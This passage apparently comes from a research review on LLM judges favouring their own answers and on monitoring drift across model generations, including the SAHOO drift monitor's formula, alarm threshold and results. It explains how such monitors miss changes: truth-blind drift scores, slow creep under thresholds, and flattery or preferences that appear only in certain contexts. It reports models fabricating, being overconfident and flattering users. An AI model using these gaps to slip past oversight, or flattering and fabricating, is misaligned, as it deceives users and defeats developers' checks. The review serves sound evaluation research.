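In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated self-preference from poor judgement. They took questions that a judge model had answered wrongly or less well than another model, and measured the probability that it voted for its own answer anyway. They then replaced that answer with a similarly bad one from a third model. If the judge was just as likely to vote for the replacement, its votes for its own answer reflected difficulty with the question rather than self-preference.

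Confusion of this kind accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average. The rest varied a lot between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.3 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for another model's. For the Qwen2.5 models, the difference grew from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. When judging news summaries, GPT-4 favoured other models' weaker summaries over its own.

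Other recent results are also mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text as judges, and found that every judge favoured its own output. Qwen-based judges also favoured related models in 9 of 12 pairings. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adjusted for differences in quality and found no significant preference within any of three model families.

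Even a slight preference could matter in a loop. Suppose a judge picks answers in its own style 52% of the time, and those answers start as half of the total. Under the K-choice rule with very large K, they would make up three quarters of the total after about 14 rounds. With 10% real data in every training set, they would settle at about 66%. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* reports one remedy from earlier work, which is to use a judge from a different model family. This removes the judge's preference for its own answers, but the next model would then learn the other family's preferences.

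### Tests can miss the change that matters

Developers can use outside tests to decide when to stop, retrain or return to an earlier version of a model, but the tests don't correct drift by themselves. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a monitor of this kind and tried it on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The model attempted 189 tasks and revised each answer for up to 20 cycles, guided by feedback on its previous attempt. Sahoo and colleagues describe no training of the weights, so the experiment tested repeated revision, and drift across generations of models could look different.

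The monitor compares each new answer with the first one and combines four kinds of change into a single score:

drift = 0.38 · meaning + 0.29 · distribution + 0.21 · structure + 0.12 · vocabulary.

The "distribution" score measures how far a batch of recent answers has moved from the original ones, and a score above 0.44 raises an alarm. The monitor also checks explicit rules, such as a ban on making things up.

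| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Maths | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

All 170 violations occurred on the truthfulness tasks, including 91 cases of fabrication and 48 of overconfidence. Yet the average drift on those tasks was well below the alarm level. This is unsurprising, because the score measures how much an answer has changed, not whether it is true. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" in "The capital of Australia is Canberra" makes the sentence false but changes only one word. The explicit rules caught the fabrications, but a developer has to think of each rule in advance, and a rule against excessive flattery is much harder to write than one against invalid code.

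The results don't show that the monitor kept drift low, because Sahoo and colleagues never ran the same tasks without it and the procedure was meant to stop whenever drift passed the threshold. They also give conflicting figures for the share of tasks on which the answers stopped improving, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. They do avoid one common mistake by comparing each answer with the first one. If a developer compared each generation only with its predecessor and ignored changes under 5 points, a trait could rise by 2 points a round, or 20 points in ten rounds, without triggering an alarm. But comparing against the first model only helps if that model behaved well, and Sahoo and colleagues note that their monitor could miss faults present from the start.

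Tests are weakest when a trait appears only in certain contexts. Suppose a model flatters 60% of users who mention that they feel discouraged, and nobody else. If 2% of users mention it, only 1.2% of all answers are flattering, and a test of 100 ordinary conversations has a 30% chance of including no flattering answers. A test of 50 discouraged users would produce about 30, but the developer would first have to suspect that discouragement triggers the flattery. In the owl experiment by Vo and colleagues, replacing the default system prompt with an empty one hid the preference completely.

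Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem for models that learn from each other's text. One model's training can substantially change the other's weights without changing its test score, because the test covers a different kind of task from the data that caused the change. They call this *preference domain mismatch*. For example, a summarising model could pick up habits from a chatbot and still score the same on summaries.

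A test can also stop being an independent check if developers use its results to decide which outputs enter the next training set. They then select for answers that pass, including flattering answers to questions that aren't on the test. To prevent this, they would have to keep some tests out of every training decision. They would also have to vary the system prompts, users and topics from one generation to the next, while repeating a fixed set of questions for comparison.
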